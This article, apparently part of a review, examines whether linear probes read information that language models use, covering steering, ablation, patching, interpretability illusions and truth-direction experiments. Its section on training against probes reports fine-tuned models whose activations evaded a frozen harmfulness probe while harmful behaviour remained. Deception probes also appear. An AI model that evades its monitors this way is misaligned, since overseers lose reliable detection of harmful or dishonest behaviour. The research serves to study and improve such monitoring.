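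A probe can check some of a verbalizer's individual claims. Dingeto trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, with extra linear outputs that kept the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. A separate probe then ranked a verbalizer's true claims about these words above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. For words outside the chosen set, the training gave no advantage. The labels for this probe came from checking whether the text contained each word, but the text can't supply labels for what a model intends.

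## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can be accurate and still read information that the rest of the model does not use, as in the earlier example of a network with the output 3a + 0b. Better decoding cannot rule this out, so researchers have to change the decoded state and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Testing use in brains

A scanner records brain activity but can't change it. To test whether a person uses a decoded pattern, neuroscientists would have to alter that pattern across many voxels and leave all other activity alone. Their existing methods, electrical stimulation and lesions, are much cruder because they affect everything a piece of tissue does.

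Such methods can still show that a region matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of face-selective regions in the human brain distorted how people perceived faces. Decoding had shown only that activity in these regions differs when people see faces rather than other objects. The stimulation showed that face perception depends on the regions, but not which information they contribute.

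Even causal evidence can make a brain region look more necessary than it is. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in zebra finches, the birds immediately sing worse, but finches with permanent damage to that region recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals.

### Three ways to change an activation

Researchers can change a language model's activation along one direction without changing the rest of it. Let x be the activation and w the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product x·w measures how far the activation extends along w.

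| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add the direction with strength α ("steering") | x + αw |
| Remove the component along the direction | x − (x·w)w |
| Replace the component with its value from another input, x′ ("patching") | x + ((x′ − x)·w)w |

For example, if x = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then x·w is 2.6. Removing the component along w gives (1.44, −1.08), which a probe along w scores as 0. But zero can be an unusual value, for example if the component normally lies between 9 and 11. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) therefore sets the component to its average.

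If the model uses a truth direction w, removing w should make the model worse at telling true statements from false ones. Pushing a false statement's activation towards "true" should make the model treat the statement as true, and pushing the other way should have the opposite effect. The model's answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

If the model uses what the probe reads, a push along the probe's direction should have much more effect than an equal push in a random direction. This comparison is necessary because any large enough push disturbs a network. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), pushes perpendicular to the probe's direction also changed a noticeable share of answers, though fewer than pushes along it. As another control, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how a push changes the probability of the correct answer with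 how it changes the probability of random words.

### Removing a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At one layer, a truth direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing that direction changed 18.1% of the answers.

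For comparison, the team used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features and removed 16 at random, which changed only 0.7% of answers. This is a weak control, because few features are active at once and removing 16 at random probably changes the activations very little.

Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe's direction took away 13.9% of the activation's length but changed only 6.8% of answers. Another set of 16 features ranked high both for alignment with the probe and for influence on the model's output. Removing these took away 5.7% of the length and changed 12.1% of answers. The model therefore uses part of what the probe reads, but the features most aligned with the probe are mostly not the ones that most influence the model's output.

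This part is less clearly a belief. Removing the more influential features from 800 statements changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" 710 times, so there were few "False" answers to change, but the removal still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. The features may simply make the model more likely to write "True".

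Tests in other models have given mixed results. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the truth directions they had found. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of falsehood raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the direction that detected every kind lowered it by about 7%. The model itself may not use the broad direction, which may combine several narrow signals, as the joint probe did in the earlier example.

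*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a larger effect of 9.1 percentage points for a correctness direction in Qwen2-7B, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. However, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing either way along a correctness direction had much the same effect, and the few answers that changed were mostly borderline cases. If the model used that direction as a sign of correctness, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

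### Why a failed intervention proves little

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on two models. The pushes were at most 8.6% of the activations' typical length, so they may have been too weak.

A direction that detects a property well may also be the wrong one for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker compared several directions for truth and sentiment in three models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In every case, the direction that best detected the property differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour. The best direction for steering lay closer to the difference between the two class means.

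Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise and leaves s. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number. Pushing the activation along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which is only noise.

Removing the probe's direction doesn't remove the information either. It turns (s + n, n) into (n + s/2, n + s/2). The old probe now scores every statement 0, but later layers can still read s from either number, with some noise. Before concluding that a model doesn't use a property, researchers should train a new probe on the altered activations and check that it fails.

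A network may also hold the same information in several places. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain while mice were preparing a movement. The area's activity soon recovered with help from the other half, but it did not recover in time when the researchers silenced both halves. In language models, later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head.

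### When a successful intervention misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

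If we patch the component along (1, 1, 0) from the input 5 into the input 1, whose hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), the result is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although it doesn't change the third number. It adds half of the difference between the two inputs' first numbers to the second number, which the network never normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John visit a store and John hands something over, and it had to name Mary as the recipient. The researchers trained a direction in one feed-forward layer so that patching it from a sentence with the first two names swapped would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's entire activation increased it by 8%. After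 the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching along the remainder reduced the preference by 13.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's actual choice of name at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also apply the test of dropping the ineffective part to the copying network, where even the third number fails, keeping only 20% of its effect.

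That 20% depends on how the remaining direction is scaled. If it is rescaled to length 1, as patching normally requires, it keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Producing an unnatural activation doesn't show that a direction is misleading either, since patching only the third number gives (1, 0, 5), which no input could produce.

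A more useful check is to compare the patch with one that replaces the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the copying network, the patch along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, a patch along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and a patch to the third number raises it by 4. These add up to 4, the effect of patching the whole activation. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0), has an effect only because the patch leaves out (1, −1, 0), which normally cancels it.

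Changing an activation along one direction can even affect the output more than replacing the whole activation. A search for the most effective direction in the copying network would find one that raises the output by about 8.3, twice as much as replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found similarly oversized effects in real models when, like Makelov and colleagues, they used distributed alignment search to train a direction to change the output. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, instead of to maximize the effect. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept.

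Probes are less prone to this problem because they aren't trained on the effects of interventions. But researchers often try several layers and intervention strengths before reporting a success, and that search can also favour interventions that work through unusual routes.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

When a model answers wrongly but a probe recovers the right answer, the model seems to have had the information it needed. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for such cases using their prompts, which assign tasks to named entities. In one experiment, a probe on the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B identified the right task in 95.3% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six tasks in the prompt.

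In another experiment, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two differed. This raised the model's accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% at the final checkpoint, but lowered it slightly early in training. The result at the final checkpoint shows that pushing along this direction can change the model's answers, but not that the model normally uses the direction.

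The right answer may also be visible in the model's output scores. A language model computes a score for every candidate and picks the highest. Suppose it always gives A a score of 0, and gives B −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers "A", but the right answer can always be read from B's score. A probe on the activations would then add no information about the right answer.

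To test this, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the output scores. On the final checkpoint's wrong answers, the activation decoder did no better than the output-score decoder. The decoders were right in 14.0% and 18.1% of cases, far below 95.3%, perhaps because this test used new wordings, the last layer and just 20 training examples per task.

A task written in the prompt is also an easy case. The model has to work out whether a statement is false, and most of the study's tests on computed information failed against its controls.

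| What the probe should recover | Why the test failed |
|---|---|
| A variable's final value in real Python code | The probe beat guessing among all possible values, but not among the values already in the prompt |
| The same value, used to repair wrong answers | Pushing towards a wrong value also repaired answers |
| The contents of boxes after several changes | The probe read the original contents (54–87%) much better than the current ones (0–29%) |
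| The output of a short program | The probe read the program's input much better than its output, and the models made too few errors to study |

One test on computed information did succeed. Six models had to follow a variable through Python programs, and when they answered wrongly, probes recovered the variable's value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would. Even in this test, the probes never did better than the output scores. A deception probe needs the same controls if the prompt contains an instruction to deceive.

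### Training against a probe

A probe's score can also change during training without a matching change in the model's behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models that comply with harmful requests, using a penalty to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the probe was frozen, the models' activations crossed its boundary and the penalty fell to zero. Much of the harmful behaviour remained, and the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

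When the researchers kept updating the probe, harmful compliance fell substantially. With updated dishonesty probes, another model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes could still detect both properties afterwards. But the less harmful models rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced disrupted text. A low score from a frozen probe is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour once training has targeted that probe.

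### Rules for drawing conclusions

Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability has better tools for observing networks than rules for drawing conclusions from what it observes. Researchers have taken decodable information as evidence of use, and a successful intervention as evidence of what a component does. The paper proposes five principles, along with a preliminary one about measurement that applies to all of them. These amount to questions that researchers should return to as evidence comes in. For the claim "this model believes the statement is false", they might be:

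| General question | For this claim |
|---|---|
| How far does the result depend on the measurement? | Does the reading change with the layer, token or training data? |
| Is this the right object to study? | Does the model hold the belief along one direction, or across several? |
| Does the model use the information? | Does its behaviour change when researchers alter the state? |
| What role does the information play? | Is it a belief, or preparation for writing "False"? |
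| How do the parts depend on one another? | Which components compute the state, and which ones read it? |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | Does the result hold for other topics, checkpoints and models? |

The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, but they help distinguish what each experiment contributes. Suppose a probe scores "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false.

Decoding shows that the activation contains information separating this statement from true ones. A text-only baseline can make it less likely that this information comes from wording alone.

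When a probe transfers to new topics, that adds evidence that it doesn't depend on one dataset. Transfer to another model adds evidence that both models contain the same information, but it's possible that neither uses it.

Intervening on the state that the probe reads can show that the model's behaviour depends on it. If researchers push this state towards "true" for the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the model then answers "True", the state affects the answer, but it could be a belief or just preparation for writing that word. To tell which, researchers could ask the model where to go to visit Australia's parliament. If the push changed a belief, the model should recommend Sydney.

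Researchers could also repeat the push after telling the model to lie. If the push makes the model treat the statement as true, it should answer "False", whereas a direction that only selects a word would still favour "True". Tiwari and colleagues removed their truth direction only while instructing the model to deceive, so their result can't distinguish between these explanations.
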